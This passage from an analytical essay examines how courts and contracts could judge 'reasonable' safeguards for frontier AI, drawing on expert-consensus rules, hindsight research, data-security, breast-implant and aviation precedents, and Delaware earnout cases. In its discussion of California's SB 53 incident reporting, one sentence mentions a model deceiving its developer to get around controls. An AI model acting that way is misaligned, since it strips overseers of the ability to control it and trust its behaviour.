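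Under Cheng's rule, a position counts as the consensus if reasonable experts should all be able to agree that it represents their community, even if some experts dissent. A simple majority is not enough, so a 60–40 split over the filter would probably fail that test. Under *Frye*, a judge excludes evidence if its methods lack general acceptance. Cheng would instead let the jury determine the consensus, and a lack of one would not keep the victims' expert out.

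The rule applies only to facts. Cheng leaves jurors to decide whether a manufacturer was negligent or should have done more testing, because these questions involve values. If AI specialists agreed that the filter would have prevented $50 million of expected harm, the jury would have to accept that figure but could still decide whether strangers should have had to bear the risk.

In *Cheng's Proposed Consensus Rule for Expert Witnesses*, the lawyer Nathan Schachtman (2022) objects that Cheng presumes without evidence that lay people can work out what an expert community believes. He predicts endless litigation over which community counts, such as whether the jury should follow cardiologists or epidemiologists when a drug may cause heart attacks. He also worries that a consensus might rest on suspect data that the losing side could no longer challenge.

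The sociologist Robert Evans (2022), in a reply also called *The Consensus Rule*, shares Cheng's wish to defer to expert communities but doubts that jurors could identify their views. Experts accept modest claims more readily than bold ones, so whether they agree depends on how a claim is phrased. Most AI specialists would probably accept that filters make misuse harder, but few would agree that a particular filter halves the risk of a disaster. Machine learning engineers, weapons specialists and professional forecasters might also each have their own consensus. Evans expects opposing expert witnesses to keep disagreeing, now about what others in their field believe.

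Cheng compares consensus to the reasonable person, a vague idea that jurors can still apply. They could consult reports from scientific academies, systematic reviews of research, or a joint statement by two researchers who disagree. Evans replies that outsiders don't know enough about how a field works to choose between rival accounts of it. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (2024), by Caudill, Collins and Evans, proposes leaving the task of identifying consensus to judges, who could hear evidence about it before trial and would improve with practice. This seems better for AI safety, where even the boundaries of the field are unsettled, though a judge would find the first such case nearly as hard as a juror would.

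Cheng accepts that experts can be wrong together. Doctors long dismissed the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, whose proponents won a Nobel Prize in 2005. But he argues that most dissenters turn out to be wrong and that courts cannot tell which ones are right. He is reluctant to make an exception even for an expert community captured by special interests, because lay people would find too many exceptions. His reluctance is hard to accept for frontier AI, where many of the specialists work for potential defendants.

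### When there is no consensus

Experts would probably have no consensus about how much the filter reduced the risk. Cheng would then return the question to the jury. He does not think the developer should win by default, which would make sense only if there were a consensus in its favour. He concedes that when experts are divided, the legal system "cannot do much better than a coin flip". Caudill and colleagues would keep the present *Daubert* test in such cases, so a judge could still exclude the victims' expert.

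Cheng suggests that when a field has developed schools of thought, jurors should pick one rather than invent their own theory. Read strictly, this would make them choose either the $50 million or the $5 million estimate, not the $27.5 million average. But jurors who average the estimates because they don't know which expert is right aren't inventing any science.

Experts seldom have a settled view on facts specific to one case, so Cheng proposes asking which method the field accepts and then deferring to an expert who has applied it. This would work fairly well for red teaming, which specialists widely accept as a way to test a filter. It would not help estimate the chance of a catastrophe, for which they have no agreed method, so the rule would settle only the easiest part of the dispute.

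### Two opposite conclusions from ignorance

Developers can argue that if nobody knows which safeguards are necessary, nobody can be at fault for leaving one out. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that negligence requires foreseeable harm and that AI companies often claim they cannot know how a model reached a harmful decision. This gives developers some support, since a company should win if it could not have foreseen a danger even with careful testing.

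But a safeguard can be necessary even if it is unproven. The juror who gave each expert an even chance didn't know whether the filter worked well, but still had good reason to think a careful company would buy it. Courts in other areas of law have sometimes ruled without waiting for science. In a 1968 Florida case that Cheng quotes, a judge wrote that "society need not tolerate homicide until there develops a body of medical literature" on the lethal agent.

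A careful company might also commission a study that could reveal which estimate is right. If the company gives each estimate an even chance, buying the filter without the study has an expected net benefit of $7.5 million. With the study, it would buy the filter only if the results showed that the filter would prevent $50 million of harm, for a net benefit of $30 million. Its expected net benefit before paying for the study would rise to $15 million, so the study is worth up to $7.5 million.

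A developer that refused to spend $1 million on such a study would look careless whichever expert was right about the filter. To prove causation, the victims would still have to show that the study would have led the developer to install the filter and that the filter would have stopped the criminal, so the experts' disagreement would matter again.

The burden of proof also gives developers a reason not to look for risks. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, warns that the threat of liability may discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but wants to make breach easier to prove when a model clearly malfunctions. Under his proposal, if a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the family could take the case to a jury without expert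 evidence of what the developer did wrong.

This would spare some victims the cost of experts, but they would still lose if the jury remained undecided. Ramakrishnan also describes a more aggressive version that would make the developer prove it had taken reasonable care, so an undecided jury would mean the developer loses. It is less clear that either version would cover the missing filter. A model that helps a criminal build a weapon has arguably failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety, but the developer would say the model simply did what its user asked.

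Critics of the companies argue instead that if no safeguard is known to work, a careful developer would not release the model. The four nonprofits that asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies make much the same argument. Negligence law does not rule it out, because declining to do something dangerous is also a precaution. Lord Reid, for example, thought people should not play cricket where it put others at substantial risk.

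The critics' argument is strongest when the danger is well established and only the remedy is in doubt. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and every available filter failed to stop it, releasing the model could be negligent even with the best safeguards on the market.

Even when the danger is uncertain, the argument needs an estimate of it. If withholding a model would cost the company and its customers $400 million, the Hand test would require it only when the release carried more than an 8% chance of a $5 billion disaster. At the 2% that both experts accept, the expected harm is $100 million, and the test does not require the company to wait. If the disaster could do $50 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the test does require it. Developers who treat a safeguard's unmeasured benefit as zero are assuming a number that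 nobody has, and so are critics who treat an unmeasured danger as enormous.

Courts can also apply strict liability to some activities that remain very risky however careful people are, which the law calls "abnormally dangerous". In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts once treated flying the same way. Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to settle what more care would have achieved, though it must still decide whether the activity is dangerous enough to qualify. Strict liability gives the nonprofits less than they want, because the blaster may continue as long as he pays for the harm. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, so victims can't count on avoiding the question of care.

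### Judging the risk after the disaster

Jurors are supposed to assess a risk as it looked before the harm occurred. This is difficult because an event seems more predictable once people know it happened, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect with a case built on the Hand formula. They played 76 Stanford students a recording of about half an hour, accompanied by slides. In the case, a city had to decide whether to pay a bridge operator $100,000 each winter to prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. They told the students that the precaution was justified if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. The students had to estimate that chance from the testimony of six witnesses who disagreed about the danger.

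Some students considered the evidence as if at a planning meeting before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24%) would have hired the operator. The others considered it as if at a trial after a flood, and 29 of 51 (57%) found that the city should have hired the operator. In about half of the trials, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, with 56% of those who heard it holding the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

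The students did not deliberate as a jury, and nobody told them that the claimant had the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the effect. But the gap is large, and it appeared when the students had every figure except the probability, the figure that AI experts would dispute. After a real disaster, hindsight would probably make the victims' expert more persuasive, which would offset some of the advantage the burden of proof gives the developer.

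Some of the change may be reasonable, because an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have failed to consider this systematically. Suppose one expert had put the chance of a disaster at 2% and another at 0.2%, and a juror had found them equally credible. A disaster is ten times as likely if the 2% estimate is right, so after one happens, she should be about 91% confident in that estimate.

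This does not help the victims in the filter case, because both experts put the risk without the filter at 2%, so the disaster was equally likely whichever expert is right. It also cannot show what the developer should have believed before the release, when no disaster had happened. Even if a juror now trusts the higher estimate and is right about the danger, the company may not have been careless.

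Expert witnesses are also prone to hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies that found it in surgeons reviewing operations and in physicians assessing a diagnosis. An AI safety specialist who first estimates the filter's value after the catastrophe may therefore overstate it in good faith. An estimate dated before the release, whether in the developer's files or an outside evaluator's report, would be better evidence of what a careful company should have known.

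## How did courts apply "reasonable" in other young or disputed fields?

American courts decided cases about data breaches, breast implants and plane crashes before specialists had settled the questions on which those cases depended. A vague duty worked fairly well for data security and aviation, where accidents were common and investigators could find out what had gone wrong. The early verdicts on breast implants have held up much less well, because jurors had to guess at a medical fact that nobody had properly studied.

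### Data security without a rulebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began policing data security under an old statute that bans "unfair" business practices and does not mention computers. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC read this as requiring companies to have reasonable security. More than fifty companies that it accused of failing to do so settled before any federal appeals court had ruled on the agency's approach, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *3rd Circuit Affirms FTC’s Cybersecurity Oversight*.

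After hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times, the FTC sued the company. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. Critics of SB 1047 later made a similar complaint, that developers could not know what reasonable care meant.

In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide*, the Third Circuit (2015) rejected Wyndham's argument that it lacked fair notice of what the law required. A civil law that regulates business gives fair notice unless it is so vague as to be "no rule or standard at all", and this one required companies to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security, which is very close to the Hand test. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but held that companies have no right to a law that eliminates them. A company can demand more certainty when a court defers to an agency's interpretation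 of a statute, but Wyndham had insisted that the FTC had no interpretation that deserved deference.

Wyndham was a clear-cut case because the FTC alleged that safeguards were missing rather than weak. According to the FTC, the company had no firewall at critical points, did not encrypt some customer files, and let some users keep the factory-set password.

Published advice also counted against Wyndham. In 2007 the FTC had issued a guide for businesses with a checklist that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches. The checklist was not binding, but the court thought the agency's expert views could have helped the company see its risk. The judges also compared the FTC's allegations with those in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, and found a close match for every one of the earlier allegations. They thought the settlements themselves were much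 less informative, because companies that settle admit nothing and the terms concern future conduct. Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015) still advised companies to keep adapting to consent decrees, frameworks and guidelines, since these outlined what "reasonable" meant.

The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable, and the company settled that December, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTC v. Wyndham Hotels Resorts LLC*. The leading case on reasonable data security therefore contains no finding about what reasonable security is. It would help a claimant against an AI developer that ran no filter and ignored repeated incidents, but would be of little use against a developer with a mediocre filter, which is the more likely defendant.

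### An order too vague to enforce

The FTC lost its next big case, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018). Someone at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer against company policy, which exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information, but the Eleventh Circuit threw the order out.

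Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD's new programme lacked some measure, "x". LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x. The FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. Nothing in the order indicates which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", the demanding standard for punishing someone who disobeys an order. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was running the company. Penalties could reach $41,484 for each violation or each day.

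The ruling leaves room for experts to give "reasonable" a meaning. Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent. He objected to an order about future conduct, which has to tell a company what to do before anyone can fairly punish it for disobeying. A jury in a negligence case looks back at what the company did, and only needs to find one expert more convincing than the other. Tjoflat also thought that a narrow order, telling LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs, might have been easy to enforce.

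The distinction matters for the nonprofits that want a San Francisco court to restrain five AI companies. The Eleventh Circuit's decision does not bind California's courts, but an order to "maintain reasonable safeguards" would invite the same objection there. An order to run a named filter on every request would avoid that objection, but the experts would have to argue over which filter to use before the court issued the order rather than after.

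The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) concluded that the decision limited the FTC's power to impose broad security programmes without specific measures. The FTC has since written more detailed orders.

### Ohio's list, and whether security improved

Ohio took a different approach in 2018, passing a law that gives a company a defence to a negligence suit over a data breach if its written security programme reasonably conformed to a framework named in the law. The named frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the controls published by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. When the publisher revises a framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021.

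Ohio courts still need experts, because "reasonably conformed" is vague and a company's security programme must suit its size and the sensitivity of its data. But comparing a company's controls with a published list is much easier for an expert than defining good security from scratch. The legislature could leave that definition to NIST and the other publishers because they had already produced standards.

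This history suggests that courts and companies can give "reasonable" some content over a decade or so, mostly by identifying failures that nobody would defend. It doesn't show that security improved. The fifty settlements measure enforcement, not prevented breaches, and neither appeals court had to consider whether the measures on the FTC's checklist work.

Time alone doesn't produce a standard, however. The policy analyst Dean Ball writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against ordinary software developers because it is hard to say what their standard of care is. Developers therefore still disclaim liability in their contracts with users. Legal standards developed much faster for protecting customer data than for writing software, probably because the same few mistakes cause so many breaches. Courts could borrow heavily from data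 security to define a frontier developer's duty to protect its model from theft, but they have no similar set of familiar mistakes to help define its duty to stop the model from helping to build a weapon.

### Breast implants: verdicts before evidence

In 1984 a jury ordered Dow Corning, a manufacturer of silicone breast implants, to pay Maria Stern about $1.7 million after she blamed her implants for an autoimmune disease. Another woman won $7.3 million in 1991. In a third case, the claimant's lawyer asked jurors to hold the manufacturer liable unless it proved it had known the implants were safe, and they awarded $25 million. By the end of 1993 Dow Corning alone faced more than 12,000 lawsuits, and it went bankrupt in 1995.

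The Mayo Clinic's study of the question, one of the first large ones, did not appear until June 1994. It found no increased risk of connective tissue disease.

The early jurors had some reason to blame Dow Corning, because they saw internal documents suggesting that it knew its implants often ruptured and leaked. They had good evidence that the company had behaved badly, but poor evidence that its behaviour had made anyone ill. The same could easily happen after an AI disaster. An email in which managers dismiss a safety warning would rightly count as evidence of carelessness, but jurors might also wrongly treat it as evidence that the missing safeguard would have worked.

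The Los Angeles Times' *Wars of 'Expert Witnesses' May Be Headed for a Truce* reported that jurors and judges in mass product-injury lawsuits often reached very different conclusions about whether the same product causes injury.

### The judges find their own experts

Judge Robert Jones had about seventy implant cases before him in the District of Oregon, and twenty-five motions from the manufacturers to exclude the women's experts. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996), he adopted a procedure that he believed was unique in federal practice and appointed scientists to advise him. According to *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the federal courts' research agency, Jones found his four advisers with the help of a professor of medicine who was also his first cousin. Their work took about four months and cost about $76,000, including the professor's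 fees.

Three of the advisers found little scientific support for the women's experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the women's epidemiologists had generally reasoned as others in the field do. Jones still excluded their testimony, partly because none of the sixteen studies they relied on showed a big enough increase in risk. Statistics alone can prove that implants probably caused a particular woman's disease only if the disease is more than twice as common among women with implants as among other women. If it is exactly twice as common, half of the women with implants who have it would have had it without them.

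This arithmetic means the victims in the filter example could not prove causation from the statistics alone. A filter that cuts the risk of disaster from 2% to 1% prevents half of the disasters that would happen without it. The Hand test requires the filter, but the chance that it would have stopped *this* disaster is exactly 50%, just short of "more likely than not". The victims would need more specific evidence, such as the criminal's saved requests.

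Judge Sam Pointer oversaw pretrial preparation of more than 27,000 federal implant cases. In 1994 he rejected a manufacturer's proposal for a national panel of experts because it would be expensive and the science was changing fast. Two years later the women's lawyers asked for one, fearing that a series of local panels would be worse for them, and he agreed. He appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge appoint expert witnesses whom both sides may question. He asked them whether the published research supported a causal link. He also asked whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their conclusions, which the parties' own experts seldom discuss unprompted.

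The panel reported in November 1998. Its epidemiologist found no association between implants and connective tissue diseases, and its toxicologist concluded that most of the animal data also suggested none. The immunologist found that many of the available studies were badly designed. The Institute of Medicine agreed with the panel in a large review the following year.

Hooper and colleagues report that claims for diseases of this kind then dropped out of settlement negotiations, and that payments fell. Defence lawyers, whose case the panel had helped, were pleased, and one said the report would give judges without scientific training the confidence to rule. Most of the women's lawyers thought the procedure had failed to resolve the science.

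The scientific dispute over silicone implants never fully ended. US regulators let them back on the general market in 2006, but patients still report fatigue, fever and joint pain after receiving them, according to *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders*. *Two hundreds cases of ASIA syndrome following silicone implants* objects that an influential analysis in 2000 excluded a study of 10,830 patients because they had reported their own symptoms. Including it would have raised the relative risk of connective tissue disease to a statistically significant 1.3. Even at that relative risk, implants would account for only about 23% of cases among women who have them (0.3 divided by 1.3), so a woman relying on this figure alone would still lose in court.

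### What the panels cost, and what they could do for AI

Deciding early did harm. Manufacturers left the business, and jurors made them pay for diseases that their products probably had not caused. Fear of the implants was a main reason women had them removed, according to studies cited in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*, though regulators and the press contributed to that fear along with the courts. But waiting would have been just as harmful if the implants had turned out to be dangerous, since sick women would have gone without compensation for a decade while researchers finished their studies.

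Neutral experts were also expensive. Pointer's panel took three years and cost about $940,000, and the lawyers appointed to represent its members cost over $1.1 million more. The people who chose the members spent about half their time checking for conflicts of interest. Even so, it emerged that one member had asked a defendant to help pay for an unrelated conference. Pointer found the member's work unbiased and kept the panel. Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases.

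An AI catastrophe would presumably qualify, and I think the case for a neutral panel is stronger in AI than the $2 million cost suggests, because that is very little beside a $5 billion claim. But conflicts of interest would be much harder to avoid in such a small field. A panel would also need to see the defendant's own records, whereas Pointer's experts could work mostly from published studies.

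A more basic difference is that the implant panel dealt with causation, not with whether manufacturers had taken reasonable precautions. Its members could say that researchers had looked for a link in large groups of women and found none. An AI panel could give a similar answer about how well a filter resists attack, but it might have to say that nobody has been able to study how much the filter reduces the chance of a pandemic. The court would then have to decide the case based on which side had the burden of proof.

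Some reformers want a more permanent arrangement. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* discusses an old proposal for a "science court" staffed by scientific judges, and the objection that it would give too few people too much power. It favours rotating panels like those that review applications for research funding. Rotation would suit AI, where a panel's expertise could quickly go out of date. Speed would also help. Technicians were still editing the videotaped testimony of Pointer's experts in March 2001, more than two years after the report, and by then most of the cases had settled.

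### Aviation: from strict liability to negligence

The first *Restatement of Torts* (1938) classed flying as ultrahazardous and therefore subject to strict liability. This rule mattered most to people on the ground, who, unlike passengers, had not chosen to fly. Many states had already adopted a 1922 model statute that imposed the same liability.

Most of those states later repealed it, and courts increasingly required proof of negligence. In 1977, the second *Restatement* still supported strict liability for damage on the ground, but few judges followed it. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane ran out of fuel and crash-landed on a garage in Seattle. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the garage's owner had to prove negligence. It reasoned that flying had become an ordinary activity and that proper care could remove most of its danger.

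By then an expert could explain what proper care was. The federal government had licensed pilots and aircraft since the 1920s. Official investigators examined crashes and published the causes, and flight recorders preserved the evidence. From 1976, pilots and controllers could also report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA. A witness in a case about an empty fuel tank could draw on all of this without having to estimate the probability of a crash from theory.

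For decades, many states made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground without asking what reasonable care required. Negligence replaced that rule once there was a body of practice against which to judge care. Choi expects AI liability to develop in much the same way. Scientific progress was not the only cause of the change in aviation law, though. Airlines had obvious reasons to prefer negligence, and legislators listened to them.

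### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

| | Data security | Breast implants | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent harm | Constant breaches | About 440,000 claims under one settlement | Regular crashes, many more near misses | Frequent for chatbots and hacking; no mass-casualty disaster |
| Shared data | Breach notices, FTC complaints | Published medical studies | Public crash reports | Some published tests; most records private |
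| Repeatable tests | Simulated break-ins | Comparisons of women with and without implants | Flight and engineering tests | Attacks on filters |
| Regulator | FTC, mostly after the event | Approval before sale, from the 1990s | Licences for aircraft and pilots | Reporting duties in California; voluntary federal review |

As a field, frontier AI is strongest in repeatable testing. Choi wrote in 2024 that AI testing was "not yet a mature science", but he thought it offered better objective evidence of a developer's care than ordinary software testing does. The field is weakest in shared data, but legislators can change that.

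California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The public AI Incident Database lists over a thousand incidents, mostly taken from news stories. It is useful for showing that a type of harm was foreseeable, but it can't show how often that harm occurs, because journalists miss many incidents and nobody counts the uses that went well.

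Near misses could still do some of the work that crashes did for aviation. Suppose that a developer's records show 40 serious attempts in a year to get help with a biological weapon, and that a filter would have stopped 30 of them. If the people it stopped were as dangerous as the rest, the filter would have cut the risk by three quarters. An expert could say so without knowing how likely any of them was to succeed. Three quarters is also comfortably above the 50% that the victims need for causation. (The people who got through were probably more skilled than the others, so the true figure would be lower.)

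Applying the Hand test requires estimating the size of the risk as well as the proportion a safeguard removes, and near misses are much less useful for estimating the size. Engineers know how an empty fuel tank leads to a crash, but specialists still disagree about how often someone who gets dangerous advice from a model could turn it into a working weapon. A record of failed attempts only partly resolves that disagreement.

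Liability may also discourage developers from investigating near misses, as Ramakrishnan warned. Pilots have less to fear from being candid, because they can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they promptly report it to NASA's system.

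## Could experts judge a safeguards clause in a pact between AI developers?

Developers can also take on duties by contract. Suppose several rivals signed a binding pact in which each promised the others to keep reasonable safeguards on its most capable models. A developer might want such a pact because it would like to spend more on safety but fears that criminals and customers would move to a rival that spends less. If one signatory later skimped on safeguards, another could sue for breach of contract, and a court would have to decide what the promise required. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on such a pact. The closest evidence comes from corporate takeovers in which the buyer promised to work hard on a product whose science was uncertain.

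### Efforts clauses and their two yardsticks

An efforts clause requires a party to make best, reasonable or commercially reasonable efforts to reach a result, without guaranteeing it. Such clauses are common when a large drug company buys a small one with an unproven product. The buyer pays part of the price at once and the rest, called an earnout, only if the product reaches milestones such as regulatory approval. Because the buyer controls the work and keeps the earnout if the product misses its milestones, the sellers want a promise that the buyer will try to reach them.

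Many contracts define the required effort by comparison. An inward-facing clause compares the company with its own usual practice. In an AI pact, it might require the safeguards that a developer normally puts on its flagship models. An outward-facing clause compares the company with similar companies, so it might require the safeguards typical of developers with comparable models.

Both standards have a weakness in a pact between rivals. The inward-facing standard compares a developer with its own usual practice, so a careless developer can stay careless, and any developer can lower the standard by changing its habits. The outward-facing standard compares a developer with its peers, so, as with industry custom, the signatories could all weaken their safeguards together and still comply.

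### What Delaware judges made of industry experts

Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its Court of Chancery hears a large share of the disputes over these clauses. Its judges decide cases without juries and explain their reasons at length, so readers can see how they assessed each witness.

*Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (Glasscock, 2024) arose from Cephalon's purchase of Ception for $250 million. Cephalon promised the sellers up to $400 million more if Ception's antibody won approval for asthma and for an inflammation of the oesophagus. The asthma treatment succeeded and the sellers received $200 million. Cephalon abandoned the oesophagus treatment after US regulators rejected its proposals, and Teva, which later bought Cephalon, did not revive it. The sellers sued for breach of contract.

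The contract required the buyers to make the efforts that "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise" would make, with due regard to cost. The sellers compared the buyers with six of the world's largest drug companies. The buyers replied that these companies were far richer, with revenues of at least $14 billion in 2010 against Cephalon's $2.2 billion. Glasscock had suggested before trial that he might compare the buyers with real companies, but after the trial he called the method "unworkable" because no other company had faced the same conditions. He instead asked what a reasonable company in the buyers' position would have done.

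The judge ruled for the buyers. They had tried to exclude Kathryn MacFarlane's opinion on the odds of regulatory approval, but he did not rely on her report and so never had to decide whether to admit it. He gave more attention to the regulators' rejections and to a 2017 review in which outside consultants told Teva that a new trial would probably fail. He mentioned two companies that had dropped other treatments for the same disease after failed trials, but only to "bolster" a conclusion he had already reached. In *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling for the reasons he gave.

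Under Glasscock's reading, the buyers had to go forward only if a reasonable company would have done so in its own interest, counting the milestone payments as a cost. A drug company profits from a successful drug, so its interests partly match the sellers'. But most of the benefit of an AI safeguard goes to third parties, so the same reading would undermine a safeguards clause. A developer that considered only its own interest might leave out many of the precautions the pact was meant to secure.

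The sellers did better in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Zurn, 2024). Alexion had bought Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody for autoimmune diseases, for $400 million plus up to $800 million in milestone payments. It promised to make the efforts "typically used by biopharmaceutical companies similar in size and scope". Zurn also found that no real company matched Alexion closely enough, and she imagined a typical one, but she used four competitors developing the same class of drug as evidence of what that company would have done.

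John Russell, the sellers' expert on drug markets, testified that all the competitors had made some clinical progress during 2020. Alexion had cut its programme's funding that April to protect a publicly announced goal of launching ten products by 2023. Zurn held that the cut fell short of the promised efforts, because the goal was peculiar to Alexion and a typical company would not have considered it. But the sellers won nothing for it, because they could not show that a milestone would have been met without the delay.

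The sellers won on Alexion's decision to end the programme in December 2021. Alexion said the drug was accumulating in volunteers' bodies for unknown reasons. Mark Robbins, the sellers' expert on drug development, noted that much higher levels in earlier tests had caused no serious harm. Zurn found him credible and concluded that the risk was only hypothetical, so a typical company would have gathered more data. She thought Alexion had really ended the programme because of the $500 million in annual savings that AstraZeneca had promised when it bought Alexion that summer.

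Zurn was much less impressed by forecasts. One expert used a database of past decisions to put the chance of approval for a drug of this kind at 39.8%, then adjusted it upward, but he offered the figure only for calculating damages. Alexion's expert thought US approval unlikely, and Alexion had its own estimate. Zurn called all three "crystal balls" and gave them no weight in deciding whether Alexion had broken its promise. She did use probabilities to calculate what the breach had cost the sellers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Calculating Pharma Earnout Damages*. Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach* (2025) reports the result.

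Zurn also discounted technical opinions given in court by Alexion employees whom nobody had qualified as experts, but she relied heavily on their earlier emails and presentations. Less than two months before trial, Alexion had reissued a study report, changing "no impact" on drug levels to "no reduction". She ignored the new version. A court would probably also give more weight to messages an AI developer's engineers sent before a release than to opinions they formed after the lawsuit began.

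*Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) concerned an inward-facing clause. Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion in earnouts. It promised to make the same efforts as it usually made for its own "priority medical device products". Only one existing product fitted that description, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, whose developers had worked to aggressive timelines with cash incentives for fast approval.

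Auris's main robot got very different treatment. Within days of the purchase, the company entered it in a contest against an in-house rival, which took more than 80 staff away from their normal work. The company then decided to combine the two robots, although its own financial projections showed a year's delay. The trial judge heard nine expert witnesses, but the findings of breach that LeGrow recounts rest largely on the company's internal documents and on the contrast with Velys. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the award in January 2026. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won it.

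These judges could decide whether a company had made the promised effort without knowing whether the product would have succeeded. That is encouraging for a safeguards pact, because an expert could show that a developer had stopped testing its filter while comparable developers kept testing theirs. Russell gave evidence of that kind. A prediction that the missing tests had raised the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point would be more speculative, and the expert would have far less data to base it on than a database of drug approvals provides.

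### Why companies sign vague promises

Companies sign billion-dollar contracts that rely on vague words like "reasonable", and the law professors Robert Scott and George Triantis explained why in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). A contract costs money to negotiate and draft, and then to litigate if there is a dispute. A precise contract is expensive to write because the drafters have to think through many situations that will never arise. Parties who use a vague term save that expense and leave a court to decide what the promise required in the one situation that did arise, with evidence that did not exist when they signed.

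Suppose a complete schedule of AI safeguards would cost $3 million to negotiate. A one-line promise of reasonable safeguards would cost $200,000, but a lawsuit over it would cost $10 million. If the chance of a lawsuit is 10%, the promise costs $1.2 million on average and is cheaper than the schedule. If the chance is 30%, the promise costs $3.2 million on average and the schedule is slightly cheaper.

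Frontier AI raises both costs. A detailed schedule would soon be out of date, and proof is expensive when specialists disagree about how to measure a safeguard's effect. Even then, a court may get the answer wrong. Scott and Triantis's argument therefore supports a vague clause only if litigation can produce reasonably accurate evidence. The parties can make that more likely by combining vague and precise terms. Johnson & Johnson's contract supplemented its efforts promise with a list of ten factors the company could consider and barred it from counting the cost of the earnouts in its decisions. An AI pact could similarly forbid signatories to cite lost sales to justify omitting a safeguard, which would avoid the problem with the *Himawan* reading.

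### When a vague clause deters

A clause can influence a developer even if courts sometimes misjudge whether the developer was careful. Its effect depends on how much more likely the developer is to lose in court if it was careless than if it was careful. That difference multiplied by the damages is the expected cost of carelessness. The clause deters carelessness if this cost exceeds what the developer would save by being careless.

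In the table, carelessness saves the developer $50 million.

| Chance of losing if careless | Chance of losing if careful | Damages | Expected cost of carelessness | What a careful developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | $200 million | $140 million | $20 million |
| 55% | 45% | $200 million | $20 million | $90 million |
| 55% | 45% | $500 million | $50 million | $225 million |

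The clause works well when courts are accurate, as in the top row. In the middle row, the evidence is so poor that a careful developer does almost as badly in court as a careless one, and the careless developer comes out $30 million ahead. Damages above $500 million would restore the deterrent, but a careful developer would then expect to pay more than $225 million for having signed, so it would be sensible to refuse.

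Very large damages may also be unenforceable. In the Delaware cases, the contracts set a payment for each milestone. The award against Johnson & Johnson for the later milestones was their $750 million face value multiplied by an 80% chance of success, or $600 million. A developer whose rival skimps on safeguards would struggle to prove how many sales it had lost, if any, and the people most at risk are not parties to the contract. The pact would therefore need to fix a sum in advance. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that punishes the breach instead of reasonably estimating the loss, and damages of $500 million for a breach that saved $50 million could look like punishment.

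It is usually better to improve the evidence. With damages of $200 million, the clause deters carelessness if a careless developer's chance of losing exceeds a careful one's by more than 25 percentage points. Experts can achieve that without being right nearly all the time. If a careless developer loses 60% of the time and a careful one 30%, carelessness costs an expected $60 million, which is more than the $50 million needed to deter it.

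The calculation assumes that the injured party always sues. Auris's former shareholders had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and nothing to fear from a trial. A rival developer would have to disclose its own safety records, and might prefer to overlook a breach if its own safeguards were no better. If injured signatories sued only half the time, the expected cost of carelessness in each row would be halved. The clause would still deter in the top row, at $70 million, but 60% and 30% would no longer be enough.

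### Making the promise easier to prove

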